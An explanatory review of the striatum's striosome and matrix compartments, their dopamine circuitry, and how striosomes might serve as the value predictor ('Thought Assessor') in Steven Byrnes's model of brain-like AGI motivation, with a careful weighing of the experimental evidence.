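# Striosomes and Matrix in the Striatum, and Steven Byrnes's Model of Brain-Like AGI

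## The two compartments of the striatum and their links to dopamine

The striatum is a large structure deep in the forebrain and the main input to the basal ganglia, a group of linked nuclei that help an animal choose its actions and learn from their results. It receives signals from almost all of the cerebral cortex and from the thalamus, and dopamine from a small group of midbrain cells. The striatum looks uniform under ordinary cell stains, but chemical stains reveal branching islands of tissue, called striosomes (or patches, in much of the rodent literature), within a surrounding matrix. The two tissues connect differently to the dopamine neurons.

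The striatum is also central to a model of motivation by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. His series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* proposes that learned predictors in the striatum, called "Thought Assessors", judge each thought as it arises. Whether striosomes could carry the value signal in such a system depends first on the anatomy.

### Spiny neurons and the standard pathways

Most neurons in the striatum are spiny projection neurons, which make up about 90% of the total in rodents and 75% in primates (Morigaki and Goto, 2017, *Striatal Vulnerability in Huntington's Disease*). The rest are interneurons, which connect only to other cells within the striatum. Each spiny neuron has 10,000 to 15,000 spines, small knobs on its branches where many of the incoming fibres end. Its axon leaves the striatum and releases GABA, a transmitter that inhibits the receiving cell, so all of the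 striatum's direct output is inhibitory.

*Surprises From the Basal Ganglia* (Graybiel, 2025) describes the standard account, now nearly 40 years old, which sorts these neurons into two pathways by the dopamine receptor they carry. Neurons with the D1 receptor form the direct pathway. They inhibit the output nuclei of the basal ganglia (the internal globus pallidus and the substantia nigra pars reticulata), which fire rapidly at rest and inhibit the thalamus. Silencing the output nuclei frees the thalamus to drive a movement. Neurons with the D2 receptor form the indirect pathway. They inhibit the external globus pallidus, which normally inhibits the subthalamic nucleus. The subthalamic nucleus then excites the output nuclei, and the movement stalls.

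Dopamine excites D1 neurons and dampens D2 neurons, so a rise in dopamine favours movement through both pathways. D1 neurons are therefore nicknamed "Go" and D2 neurons "No-Go". These labels are too simple, since recordings in mice show both populations active together when a movement starts. That result fits well with an older proposal that the direct pathway helps the intended movement while the indirect pathway suppresses competing movements.

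### Islands in the mosaic

Anatomists found the compartments by chemically labelling brain tissue. In 1976 Pert, Kuhar and Snyder, in *Opiate receptor*, labelled opiate receptors in the rat brain with a radioactive drug and found them clustered in parts of the striatum. Two years later Ann Graybiel and Clifton Ragsdale stained striatal tissue from humans, monkeys and cats for acetylcholinesterase, the enzyme that breaks down the transmitter acetylcholine. They saw pale, enzyme-poor zones against a darker background and named them striosomes, as the review *La organización compartimental del estriado humano* (1999) recounts. Herkenham and Pert later compared serial sections of the same rat striatum and found that the opiate-receptor clusters matched the enzyme-poor zones.

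They are islands only in cross-section. In three dimensions, according to Lopez-Huerta, Nakano and colleagues (2015), in *The neostriatum*, striosomes form a winding labyrinth with finger-like branches. Laboratories now identify them mainly by the mu-opioid receptor, which is dense in striosomes, and identify the matrix by calbindin, a calcium-binding protein. The other differences, as reviewed by Fujiyama, Takahashi and Karube (2015), in *Morphological elucidation of basal ganglia circuits contributing reward prediction*, and by Karube, Kobayashi and Fujiyama (2025), in *Matrix-biased excitatory and inhibitory inputs to the striatum*, are these:

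| | Striosomes | Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Share of striatal volume | 10–20% | 80–90% |
| Mu-opioid receptor | Dense | Sparse |
| Calbindin | Low | High |
| Acetylcholinesterase stain | Pale | Dark |
| Time of development | Earlier | Later |
| Favoured cortical input | Limbic and prefrontal areas, such as the orbitofrontal cortex | Motor, sensory and association areas |
| Favoured thalamic input | Midline nuclei | Intralaminar nuclei |
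| Favoured target in the substantia nigra | Pars compacta (dopamine neurons) | Pars reticulata (output neurons) |

"Limbic" here means the parts of the cortex tied to emotion and bodily need. The thalamic inputs to the two compartments also differ in origin, and the matrix receives about three times as much thalamic input as the striosomes. These inputs end on different parts of the cell. Fujiyama and colleagues found that 84% of thalamic synapses in striosomes were on spines, while 70% of those in the matrix were on the shafts of dendrites. Because synapses on spines tend to change strength more readily, the researchers infer that the thalamic input to striosomes is more open to learning. This is a reasonable inference from structure, but they did not measure learning.

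Neighbouring spiny neurons inhibit one another, but apparently not across the border between striosomes and matrix. Lopez-Huerta and colleagues put a light-sensitive channel into the matrix neurons of mice. A flash of light produced strong inhibitory currents in other matrix neurons but none in the seven striosomal neurons they recorded, even close to the border. Exciting striosomal neurons had no effect on the four matrix neurons they recorded. These samples are small, and interneurons with branches on both sides of the border could still link the two compartments locally.

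### Routes from striosomes to the dopamine neurons

The substantia nigra, a nucleus of the midbrain, has two parts. The pars compacta holds the dopamine neurons that supply most of the striatum, and the pars reticulata is one of the output nuclei described above, involved in controlling movement. In *The neostriatal mosaic*, Gerfen (1984) traced fibres in the rat and found that patches project to the pars compacta, while the matrix projects to the pars reticulata.

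Tracing shows where a fibre goes but reveals little about how strong its synapses are. Fujiyama and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier optogenetic experiment, which used light to activate chosen neurons, found only very weak contacts from spiny neurons, including striosomal ones, onto dopamine neurons. But McGregor, McKinsey and colleagues (2019) later used a better tool, a mouse line that labels striosomal neurons by their time of birth. In *Functionally Distinct Connectivity of Developmentally Targeted Striosome Neurons*, they report that these neurons are the predominant striatal input to the dopamine neurons of the pars compacta.

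Many of these fibres twine around bundles of dopamine-cell branches that hang down into the pars reticulata, forming what is called a striosome–dendron bouquet. Graybiel notes that in brain slices, the striosomal input can silence the dopamine neurons completely, and that a large rebound of firing follows when the input stops. *Two Coordinates for Dopamine in the Basal Ganglia* (Horváth and Mirnics, 2026) reports that this inhibition also grows with repeated stimulation, and that inhibition from the pallidum produced no rebound under the same tests. A striosomal burst can thus lower dopamine and then briefly raise it, which makes it hard to describe the pathway simply as a brake.

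A longer route passes through the lateral habenula, a small nucleus whose neurons fire more when a monkey sees a cue that predicts no reward and less when it sees one that predicts reward. These neurons inhibit dopamine neurons, mostly through a relay in the brainstem. Cells at the border of the internal globus pallidus drive the habenula, and most of them appear to excite it, according to *Diverse sources of reward value signals in the basal ganglia nuclei* (Hong and Hikosaka, 2013).

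Striosomes feed this circuit. In *Predominant Striatal Input to the Lateral Habenula in Macaques Comes from Striosomes*, Hong, Amemori and colleagues (2018) stimulated points in the striatum of awake macaques while recording from the habenula, and later stained the tissue to see which compartment they had hit. Most of the effective striatal input came from striosomes. The signs of the connections imply that this route opposes the direct projection, because a striosomal neuron that inhibits an excitatory border cell quiets the habenula, which reduces the inhibition of dopamine neurons. Striosomal activity could therefore lower dopamine through the direct projection and raise it through the habenula, and the wiring diagram alone does not show which effect is stronger.

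### A second pair of direct and indirect pathways

Until recently, most accounts described a D1 pathway from striosomes to the dopamine neurons but did not explain the role of the D2 cells in striosomes. Lazaridis, Crittenden and colleagues (2024), in *Striosomes Target Nigral Dopamine-Containing Neurons via Direct-D1 and Indirect-D2 Pathways*, a preprint from Graybiel's group at MIT, described an indirect pathway from these D2 cells to the dopamine neurons. The journal version appeared in *Current Biology* in November 2024 as *Striosomes control dopamine via dual pathways paralleling canonical basal ganglia circuits*.

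The group first traced connections with a modified rabies virus, which spreads backwards from a chosen neuron to the cells that synapse on it. Nearly 80% of the striatal cells it reached from dopamine neurons lay in striosomes (1,544 cells in four mice), compared with fewer than 10% of those it reached from the pars reticulata (1,434 cells in three mice). If striosomes fill a fifth of the tissue, a given volume of striosome holds about sixteen times as many cells that synapse on dopamine neurons as the same volume of matrix.

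Striosomal D2 neurons take a different route, ending in a central zone of the external globus pallidus, while matrix D2 neurons end in the region around it. About 80% of the pallidal cells that the virus reached from the dopamine neurons were in that central zone. Under the light microscope, striosomal terminals touched these cells. Striosomal D2 neurons therefore seem to inhibit pallidal cells that would otherwise inhibit dopamine neurons.

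The two populations are wired in opposite ways, so they should have opposite effects on dopamine release, and Lazaridis and colleagues found that they do. The researchers let mice wander in a small arena, activated one population at a time with eight-second trains of light, and measured dopamine release in the striatum with a fluorescent sensor.

- Stimulating the D1 striosomal population lowered dopamine. The mice moved less and spent more time sniffing, rearing and grooming.
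- Stimulating the D2 striosomal population raised dopamine, and the mice moved much more.

Both effects on movement are the opposite of the standard Go and No-Go pattern in the matrix. A neuron's effect on behaviour therefore depends on where its axon goes and is not determined by its receptor type alone.

The same group also recorded natural activity while mice ran a T-maze. The correct arm gave a reward 75% of the time, and the correct side switched without warning every 7 to 24 trials. In the inner (dorsomedial) part of the striatum, dopamine peaked at the turn, while D1 striosomal activity showed roughly the reverse pattern, high at the start and end of the run and low at the turn. In the outer (dorsolateral) part, D1 striosomal activity instead rose and fell with dopamine.

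Two results from the maze are hard to reconcile with any simple account based on reward. Neither striosomal population responded differently depending on whether the mouse got its reward. The D1 signal carried information about the value of a choice, judged by recent rewards, only for high-value turns towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere. Decoding this value from dopamine worked slightly better.

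This study's mouse lines mark the two populations only approximately. The D2 line also labelled scattered cells in what looked like matrix, and Talia Lerner, a neuroscientist at Northwestern University, points out in The Transmitter's *Newly characterized striatal circuits add twist to 'go/no-go' model of movement control* that the markers missed some striosomal neurons. The eight seconds of synchronized firing are also very unlike normal activity. Graybiel adds that nobody has yet tested how the two pathways affect learning, or found the central pallidal zone in primates. The journal abstract calls for "a major conceptual reformulation" of the direct–indirect model, while *The Basal Ganglia Upside Down* (Rocha, Freire and Brimblecombe, 2026) presents the findings as a refinement of it.

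### Where the division blurs

Both compartments project to the external globus pallidus, but Karube and colleagues found in rats that the fibres it sends back to the striatum strongly favour the matrix. When they stimulated these returning fibres with light, they recorded inhibitory currents in spiny neurons and in cholinergic interneurons of the matrix. Excitatory fibres from motor cortex and the ventral thalamus also favoured the matrix. The researchers suggest that cortex and thalamus excite the matrix and the pallidum together, and that the pallidum then reduces the matrix's response. Striosomes would get much less of this fast inhibition, which fits a role further from the moment-to-moment control of movement.

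Most contrasts between the compartments are matters of degree. Smith, Klug and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic-Based Dissection Unveils the Inputs and Outputs of Striatal Patch and Matrix*, mapped inputs and outputs across the whole mouse brain and found that both compartments receive limbic and sensorimotor signals. Both also project to the pars compacta. The study also described "exo-patch" cells, which sit in the matrix but resemble striosomal neurons in chemistry, wiring and electrical behaviour. Stains that mark the borders of striosomes therefore misclassify these cells as matrix.

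The matrix can also affect dopamine. Horváth and Mirnics point to matrix fibres that can inhibit dopamine neurons directly, and to an indirect effect through the pars reticulata. Cells there inhibit neighbouring dopamine neurons, so a matrix neuron that silences those cells can release the dopamine neurons from inhibition. Most of this evidence comes from rodents. It supports the claim that striosomes have a stronger direct connection to dopamine neurons than the matrix does, but rules out the claim that they have the only one.

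### Reward prediction error and the actor–critic scheme

Access to dopamine neurons matters because many of them respond to reward prediction error, the difference between the outcome an animal gets and the one it expected. In recordings from monkeys, these neurons fired more when the animal got an unexpected drop of juice, changed little when the drop was fully expected, and fired less when an expected drop did not come.

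Temporal-difference learning, a method from computer science, computes such an error at every step and does not wait for the final outcome. It gives each situation, or state, a value V: the reward to be expected from there on, with later rewards counting for less. The error on moving from state s to the next state s′ is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward received on the way and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the value of what comes later. The learner then moves V(s) a fraction of the way in the direction of the error.

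Suppose a rat hears a tone, then sees a light, then gets a drop of sugar worth 1. Let γ be 0.9, let each update add half the error, and start all values at 0. On the first trial, the step from tone to light produces no error because both values are 0. The sugar then produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of the light rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the light already predicts some reward, so the step from tone to light produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and the value of the tone rises to 0.225. The sugar is now less surprising, and its error falls to 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5.

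After many trials, the light has a value of 1 and the tone 0.9, and the sugar produces no error. The error has moved from the sugar to the earliest cue that predicts it, much as the response of dopamine neurons does. If the experimenter withholds the sugar, the error is 0 − 1 = −1.

Values alone do not determine which action to take, so the actor–critic scheme adds a second learner, the actor. The critic stores the values used to compute the error, and this error also adjusts the actor's preference for each action in each state. If the rat had pressed a lever during the tone to turn on the light, the error of 0.45 on the second trial would have strengthened the lever press before any sugar arrived. The scheme is attractive mainly because an action often comes long before its reward, and the critic's error can adjust the actor's preferences in the meantime.

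For a brain to work this way, one error signal has to reach both learners, and the anatomy allows it. Fujiyama and colleagues report that every dopamine neuron they traced from the substantia nigra had branches in both striosomes and matrix, though cells in the upper tier of the pars compacta branched more in the matrix and cells in the lower tier branched more in striosomes. James Houk and colleagues had already proposed that the matrix is the actor and the striosomes are the critic. Their idea has been hard to test because the compartments are intertwined.

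## What Thought Assessors are and where Byrnes places them

Byrnes's model also has rough counterparts to an actor and a critic, but its critic evaluates thoughts and works alongside many other predictors that forecast bodily reactions such as goosebumps or a racing heart. Byrnes presents the model as his own view, not neuroscience consensus. Much of his argument relies on introspection and on what would be useful to an animal.

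### From thought to teaching signal

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and starts life with no useful content. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes it as the part that models the world, generates plans and predicts how well they will work. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists mostly of innate circuits. In *Big picture of phasic dopamine* (2021), an early version of the theory, Byrnes estimated that up to 96% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch.

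The loop starts in the Thought Generator, roughly the cortex, which selects one thought. A thought can be a plan, a memory, a tune or a view of the scene ahead. The senses and past learning limit which thoughts are possible. For example, a person looking at an empty desk can imagine a cat on it but cannot see one there.

The Thought Assessors then take this thought as their input. Each is a learned predictor of one signal in the Steering Subsystem. For instance, thinking about eating a sweet raises the output of the predictor for sweet tastes before any sweet is in reach. Byrnes calls the set of outputs a "scorecard". Genes determine which signals are on it, so he writes that everyone has a predictor for goosebumps but nobody has one for debt. The brain learns from experience how to predict each signal.

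The scorecard lets innate circuits respond to learned concepts. Each brain learns its own pattern of neurons for the concept of debt, so no innate circuit could recognise it. But a predictor for the stress hormone cortisol can learn that thoughts of unpaid bills tend to precede stress, and its output means the same thing in every brain.

The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information about pain, hunger, taste and a few innately recognised sights, such as a slithering snake. It then releases hormones, triggers some movements and sets the valence, a single signal of whether the current thought is good or bad. A thought with positive valence persists and can drive action, while one with negative valence fades and the Thought Generator produces another.

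People therefore often compare two plans, such as going to the gym or to the café, by thinking about one and then the other. Byrnes argues that two such thoughts use the same pools of cortical neurons in different patterns, so the cortex cannot hold both at once. He cites recordings by Johnson and Redish (2007), in which the hippocampus of rats at a fork in a maze represented the two routes in turn.

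The Steering Subsystem sends each Thought Assessor a teaching signal, which is the value the predictor should have given a moment earlier. If a ball hits someone in the face, an innate circuit signals afterward that a flinch was due, and the flinch predictor learns which sights came just before. The valence signal also trains the Thought Generator to produce thoughts that score well. In reinforcement learning terms, the Thought Generator combines the actor with a model of the world, and the valence predictor is the critic.

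This arrangement would explain why people have only indirect control over many bodily reactions. Few people can cry on command, but some can make themselves cry by picturing kittens shivering in the rain, because the predictor for crying has learned to respond to that thought.

### Two modes and a sweater

Each Thought Assessor predicts only a fraction of a second ahead; Byrnes uses 0.3 seconds as an example. It gains a longer range because the Steering Subsystem can set a signal in two ways. In override mode, innate circuits fix the value. In defer-to-predictor mode, the Steering Subsystem adopts the predictor's own guess. For valence, let G be the valence guess, R the value from the innate circuits and v the actual valence. Byrnes's verbal description then amounts to:

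v = R in override mode

v = G in defer-to-predictor mode

error = v(t + 0.3 seconds) − G(t)

His main example is a person downstairs who feels cold and thinks of fetching a sweater from upstairs. The walk takes thirty seconds and brings no warmth, so something else must keep the person going. To use invented numbers, suppose the valence guess for this thought starts at +2, putting on the sweater causes an override of +8, and each error shifts the guess by half the error.

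- On the stairs, the innate circuits have no evidence either way, so the actual valence equals the guess of +2. The thought persists and the person keeps walking. The error is zero and nothing changes.
- The sweater goes on, and its warmth triggers the override. The error is 8 − 2 = 6, which raises the guess to 5.
- The next time, the thought has a valence of +5 from the foot of the stairs. The override then raises the guess to 6.5, and further repetitions bring it close to 8.

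In the earlier rat example, value moved back one step per trial, but here it reaches the foot of the stairs after a single trip, because the thought "I'm getting my sweater" is active the whole way and the same input gives the same output. Byrnes uses such lasting thoughts to explain long-range plans. If value had to move back 0.3 seconds at a time, a person would need roughly ten million holidays to learn to plan one a month ahead.

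Learning can also happen without an override. Suppose the guess is 5, and halfway up the person remembers that the sweater is in the wash, a thought whose guess is −1. The new guess serves as the teaching signal for the old thought, so the error is −1 − 5 = −6 and the old guess falls to 2. This is temporal-difference learning with no reward and no discounting.

Some changes of thought should not cause learning. If a phone alarm interrupts a student doing algebra, the resulting drop in valence is not evidence against the last step of the calculation. Byrnes therefore adds a mechanism that briefly sets the learning rate to zero, and he attributes it to a pause in the firing of the striatum's cholinergic interneurons.

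The same circuit could handle fear. Byrnes retells a story from the psychiatrist David Burns, who as a schoolboy stood terrified at the top of a ladder for about fifteen minutes until his fear suddenly vanished for good. Byrnes suggests that the fear predictors kept firing because nothing in the situation changed, until an innate circuit overrode them and calmed the body, producing an error that retrained them. The story fits this model, but it fits equally well with a simpler account in which fear fades when the expected harm doesn't arrive.

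Byrnes has not simulated the circuit, and readers have found gaps in his description. One reader pointed out that in defer-to-predictor mode, any output that repeats every 0.3 seconds has zero error, so the circuit might oscillate. Byrnes agreed that the error would be zero but replied that a predictor with a fixed input and slowly changing synapses would give a steady output.

Another reader objected that a guess can change the override it is supposed to predict. In Byrnes's running example, digestive enzyme production, too much triggers an override to 0, and too little during a meal triggers an override to 10. Byrnes answered that learning stops when the guess matches the average override. At a guess of 1.7, for instance, 83% of overrides might go to 0 and 17% to 10, which average 1.7. But he conceded that "prediction" usually suggests a forecast of some independent event. The point applies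 to valence too, since a high guess keeps the person climbing towards the sweater and so helps bring about the override.

### The next reward or the sum of rewards

The valence guess also differs from a textbook value because Byrnes's critic learns to estimate only the value of the next override, whenever it comes, while a textbook critic estimates the sum of all future rewards. Byrnes calls these the "switch" and "summation" versions, respectively.

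On a path with two rewards of +1 and no discounting, the summation rule and the switch rule both give a value of 1 after the first reward, because only one reward remains. At the start of the path, the summation rule gives 1 + 1 = 2, while the switch rule gives 1 because the first override replaces everything that follows it.

The two rules give the same result when only one reward arrives. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, received +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end of each game, so either rule would have worked. The switch rule, however, requires that the earlier moves have no reward at all, because a reward of zero would count as an override to zero. The classic dopamine recordings used one drop of juice per trial, so they also do little to distinguish the two rules.

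Byrnes prefers the switch for brains because of how people remember pain. A stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds does not seem twice as bad as one that hurts for 20, and he says he could not tell them apart five minutes later. This is weak evidence, as he partly admits, because a summation rule can produce the same behaviour if the reward depends on value. In the notation used earlier, setting the reward r to R − V(s′) makes r + V(s′) equal to R, which is the switch rule.

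Byrnes argues that the switch rule need not make an animal grab a small treat now and ignore a disaster tomorrow, because a person who knows about the disaster will think of it, and the whole thought will then have negative valence. Foresight therefore depends on the Thought Generator rather than the critic. A delayed harm that never enters the thought would not affect its valence, though a textbook critic could learn to account for it.

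### The Dead Sea salt experiment

A valence guess alone cannot explain how quickly an animal's wants change with its needs. In 2013 the neuroscientists Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that the appearance of one lever meant a squirt of water about as salty as the Dead Sea into the mouth, and that another lever meant sugar. The rats learned to shrink from the salt lever. The researchers then gave them injections that made their bodies crave salt for the first time. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it, though they had not tasted any salt since the injections.

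A critic that stores only a value for each cue would still rate the lever as bad, since nothing good had ever followed it. Adding the craving as an input would not obviously help, because the critic had never been trained in that state. In Byrnes's model, a separate Thought Assessor still correctly predicts the taste of salt. The Steering Subsystem combines that prediction with the body's need for salt and overrides the negative valence guess with a positive one. The override also trains the valence guess to be higher next time.

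The experiment shows that the brain predicts specific outcomes and weighs them against current needs, but it does not show that the brain uses Byrnes's circuit to do so. A planner that predicted the taste of salt and then calculated its current value would behave the same way. Byrnes thinks that a 2007 model by Dranias, Grossberg and Bullock can handle such shifts in appetite. He is less convinced by a 2020 model by Jessica Mollick, Randall O'Reilly and colleagues, although Mollick told him that information about the body's state can reach the ventral striatum in that model too.

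### Striatum, amygdala and septum

In the current version of the series, most Thought Assessors are groups of spiny projection neurons in what Byrnes calls the "extended striatum". This includes the ordinary striatum and two neighbouring areas with similar cells, the lateral septum and part of the amygdala. He assigns different Thought Assessors to different regions.

| Part of the model | Where Byrnes places it |
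|---|---|
| Valence guess, and the critics of a few narrower learning systems | Most of the extended striatum |
| Dozens to hundreds of "visceral" predictors, for cortisol, freezing, goosebumps and so on | Parts of the amygdala and lateral septum, and the shell of the nucleus accumbens (the outer zone of the lower striatum) |
| Targets of the predictors' output | Both segments of the globus pallidus, both parts of the substantia nigra, and cell groups in the hypothalamus |
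| Teaching signals | Dopamine neurons |

Byrnes adds that some cells in layer 5 of the cortex behave rather like Thought Assessors. Unusually, he counts the globus pallidus and the substantia nigra as parts of the Steering Subsystem.

Each of the narrower learning systems trains one skill with its own reward. *Big picture of phasic dopamine* gives birdsong as an example. In songbirds, fewer than 15% of the dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region next to the substantia nigra, project to the song circuits, and these are the ones that respond to errors in the song.

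The visceral predictors need dopamine to signal more than reward errors. In *Dopamine-supervised learning in mammals & fruit flies* (2021), Byrnes argued that a dopamine signal can also teach a circuit the correct value of one output, and that 47 such signals could train 47 outputs. He cites Verharen and colleagues (2020), who described dopamine neurons that fire in bursts when something bad happens. Four of the five regions these neurons supply contain visceral predictors on his map. A burst there makes sense if it teaches a circuit that freezing was the right response.

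Byrnes calls the evidence for this map less than solid. An earlier version of the series claimed that almost any link between dopamine and behaviour would probably fit the model. One reader objected that a theory compatible with every recording predicts very little, and Byrnes agreed that the passage had problems. Sharper tests are possible in principle, because the model implies that each small group of visceral neurons has its own innate target and its own matching dopamine signal. Nobody has yet mapped enough of these loops to check.

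Byrnes has also changed his anatomical claims a great deal. In 2021 he placed the visceral predictors in the amygdala and in loops between the frontal cortex and the lower striatum. He also held that no part of the brain performs temporal-difference learning, though such learning is now central to his account. In July 2021, *Neuroscience things that confuse me right now* listed the division of labour among these areas as an open question. When he revised the series in July 2024, he wrote that he had been "really confused about lots of things in 2022". He removed a long discussion of anatomy, much of which he judged incorrect, and most of a passage on the diversity of dopamine neurons, after the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw corrected his reading of one study.

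### What Byrnes has written about striosomes

Byrnes's current account of Thought Assessors in the series does not mention striosomes or the matrix, and neither do his two general surveys of the subject from 2021. He mentioned the distinction in June 2021, when he compared his ideas with the two published models that he later checked against the salt experiment. The diagram by Mollick and colleagues splits the ventral striatum into patch-like and matrix-like areas. Byrnes wrote that he had left this split out "mainly just for reasons of scope", had not thought hard about it and had "no particular objections".

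The diagram by Dranias and colleagues includes striosomes by name. Byrnes thought its overall flow was very close to his own, in which the hypothalamus and brainstem compute the reward, the frontal cortex and ventral striatum compute the expected reward, and the brain subtracts one from the other. But his comments treated the ventral striatum as a whole and did not give striosomes a separate role.

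These remarks are weak evidence today because they accompanied *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, to which Byrnes added a warning of "important errors" in January 2023. He later wrote that practically all of its neuroanatomy was at least partly wrong, and he called its account of how the brain computes the prediction error "very strange". His later silence is not evidence against striosomes, because he has said that he withholds many opinions about the basal ganglia and dopamine that might help people build powerful AI without making it safer.

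The idea that striosomes carry the valence guess is therefore an inference from Byrnes's model, and it does not fit the model neatly. He assigns most of the extended striatum to the valence guess and a few similar critics, but striosomes are much smaller in total than the matrix. If he is right about where the valence guess is, most of its neurons must be in the matrix.

A narrower version would fit better, in which striosomes might carry the valence guess to the dopamine neurons while the matrix carries it to the other targets on Byrnes's list. Whether the brain needs a separate route to the dopamine neurons depends on whether dopamine carries the teaching signal itself or the error, which Byrnes leaves open. If it carries the teaching signal, each Thought Assessor can compare that signal with its own guess inside the striatum. If it carries the error, the guess must first reach the dopamine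 neurons, or the cells that drive them, so that it can be subtracted from the teaching signal.

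## The case for striosomes as the brain's value predictor

If dopamine neurons signal an error, they need input from neurons that predict the reward, and striosomes are the best-known candidate. For this to be right, striosome activity has to track expected reward, and changing that activity has to change what an animal learns. The matrix also has to do a different job, or the distinction between them would explain little. The evidence that striosomes track reward is fairly good, but the evidence on learning is mixed, and very little of it tests the matrix directly.

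### Two versions of the critic

Houk, Adams and Barto set out the original proposal in a 1995 book chapter. In their model, a striosomal neuron learns to respond to patterns of cortical input that tend to come before a reward. When such a pattern appears, the neuron fires and affects the dopamine neurons by two routes. A fast, indirect route through the subthalamic nucleus excites them, producing a burst at the cue. A slower, direct route inhibits them for long enough to cancel the excitation that the reward would cause. If no reward comes, only the inhibition remains and dopamine firing dips.

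Each dopamine burst also strengthens recently active synapses in both compartments. In striosomes this improves the prediction, while in the matrix it makes the action that led to the reward more likely. *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement* (Koszeghy and Passecker, 2026) summarizes the role of matrix neurons as generating the signals that command actions or represent plans.

The PVLV model ("primary value, learned value") divides the critic's work differently. Randall O'Reilly and colleagues introduced it in 2007, and Byrnes discussed a later version, published in 2020 by Mollick, O'Reilly and colleagues. In PVLV, the amygdala drives the dopamine burst at the cue. Patch-like neurons in the ventral striatum learn when the reward is due and cancel the dopamine response to it, and the lateral habenula produces the dopamine dip if the reward doesn't come.

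The models therefore predict different effects from silencing the striosomes. In the 1995 model, dopamine neurons would respond less to the cue and more to the expected reward. In PVLV, silencing only the patch-like neurons would restore the response to the reward but leave the burst at the cue largely intact.

### Recordings during conditioning

For decades, researchers could not tell which compartment a recorded neuron belonged to. Bloem, Huda and colleagues (2017) solved this in *Two-photon imaging in mice shows striosomes and matrix have overlapping...* by labelling striosomal neurons based on when they were born. They imaged both compartments simultaneously in five mice, using a calcium indicator that glows more brightly when a neuron fires. On each trial, the mice heard one of two tones for 1.5 seconds. Half a second later, they got a drop of water on 80% of trials with one tone and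 20% of trials with the other.

After training, the tones activated 15.0% of the 727 striosomal neurons recorded and 8.1% of the 1,977 matrix neurons, and the average response was also stronger in striosomes. The striosomal response rose sharply around the session in which the mice began to lick more for the better tone, so it was not just a reaction to sound. It grew further in two mice that had five extra sessions.

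This is good evidence that striosomes emphasise cues for reward, but the matrix responded to the cues too. Both compartments responded more to the 80% tone, and at the end of normal training striosomes distinguished the two tones no better than the matrix. Striosomes distinguished them better only in the two mice with extra training. The matrix is also much larger. If striosomes fill 15% of the tissue and cells are equally dense throughout, these percentages imply that about three-quarters of the cue-responsive neurons are in the matrix.

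Neurons also responded more during licking for a reward if the previous trial had gone unrewarded, and this effect was larger in the matrix than in striosomes. The mice licked the same amount in either case, so movement is unlikely to explain the effect.

The results at the time of reward are less clear. In one analysis, striosomal neurons distinguished rewarded from unrewarded trials better than matrix neurons did, but Bloem and colleagues concluded that the compartments did not differ significantly in outcome-related activity. They also found no prominent response in either compartment when an expected reward was omitted. This counts against models in which striosomes signal that a reward is missing. It is less of a problem if striosomes act as a critic, because a critic only has to supply the prediction, and the drop in dopamine neurons' firing can arise in those neurons. A bigger difficulty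 is that most task-related neurons in both compartments were active during licking after the reward, when a pure prediction should already have ended.

Yoshizawa, Ito and Doya (2018), in *Reward-Predictive Neural Activities in Striatal Striosome Compartments*, followed the same neurons for weeks through a thin lens in the dorsomedial striatum. They recorded 122 striosomal neurons in five mice. In three control mice they recorded another 83 neurons from both compartments, so the study compares striosomes with a mixture of the two rather than with matrix alone. Four odours predicted a large drop of water, a small drop, nothing or a puff of air to the face, and the researchers omitted each outcome on 20% of trials.

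They defined an early stage, when the mice first licked more for the large drop than for nothing, and a late stage, when licking also distinguished the small drop from both. After removing the part of the activity that licking could explain, they counted the neurons whose response to the odour matched the coming outcome:

| Outcome predicted | Stage | Striosomal neurons | Mixed control neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
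| Size of reward | Early | 10% | 13% |
| Size of reward | Late | 11% | 1% |
| Air puff | Early | 14% | 2% |
| Air puff | Late | 13% | 4% |

Striosomes predicted reward better than the control group only in the late stage, which agrees with the effect of extra training in the 2017 experiment. In that stage, 93% of the reward-predicting striosomal neurons fired more for larger rewards, as they would have to if striosomes were a critic that subtracts expected reward from the dopamine signal. Earlier in training, only half did.

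The percentages are small, however, and about 5% of neurons would pass Yoshizawa and colleagues' statistical threshold by chance. Only two striosomal neurons predicted reward in both stages, about as many as expected if predicting reward in one stage did not make a neuron more or less likely to predict it in the other. If striosomes store a value, different neurons store it at different stages of learning.

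A neuron that represents overall value should fire more for an odour that predicts water and less for one that predicts an air puff, but most of the striosomal neurons that predicted the puff fired more for its odour. Yoshizawa and colleagues suggest that these cells might help compute salience, or how much an event matters, whether it is good or bad. They could also be separate predictors of unpleasant events, in which case striosomes would contain more than the valence guess.

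### Changing striosomal activity

Recordings cannot show whether an animal needs these signals to learn. Friedman, Hueske and colleagues (2020), in *Striosomes Mediate Value-Based Learning Vulnerable in Age and a Huntington's Disease Model*, studied mice learning to respond differently to favourable and unfavourable options. Learning correlated with calcium signals in striosomes but not in the matrix. The researchers then gave neurons engineered receptors that let a drug excite or inhibit them (chemogenetics). Exciting and inhibiting striosomes changed the mice's engagement with the task in opposite directions, while manipulating the matrix had no such effect.

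Learning-related activity in striosomes was weaker in old mice and severely disturbed in a mouse model of Huntington's disease. In mice that learned, inhibitory interneurons had stronger connections to striosomal neurons than to matrix neurons. The group's computer model suggests that this inhibition helps the striosomal signal stand out from background activity.

Of these experiments, this one provides the strongest evidence that striosomes have a role of their own, because the researchers manipulated both compartments. But engagement is different from learning a value. A mouse may know which option is better and still be less willing to take part, and dopamine directly affects that willingness. A better test of value learning would silence striosomes only during training, then restore their activity and check what the mouse had learned.

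Older evidence comes from a 1998 experiment in which Norman White and Noboru Hiroi let rats press a bar to deliver a small electric current to their own striatum. The sites that rats would work to stimulate were preferentially in striosomes. This suggests that activity there is rewarding, but the current also excites fibres that pass near the electrode, including dopamine fibres, so the reward may not have come from striosomal neurons.

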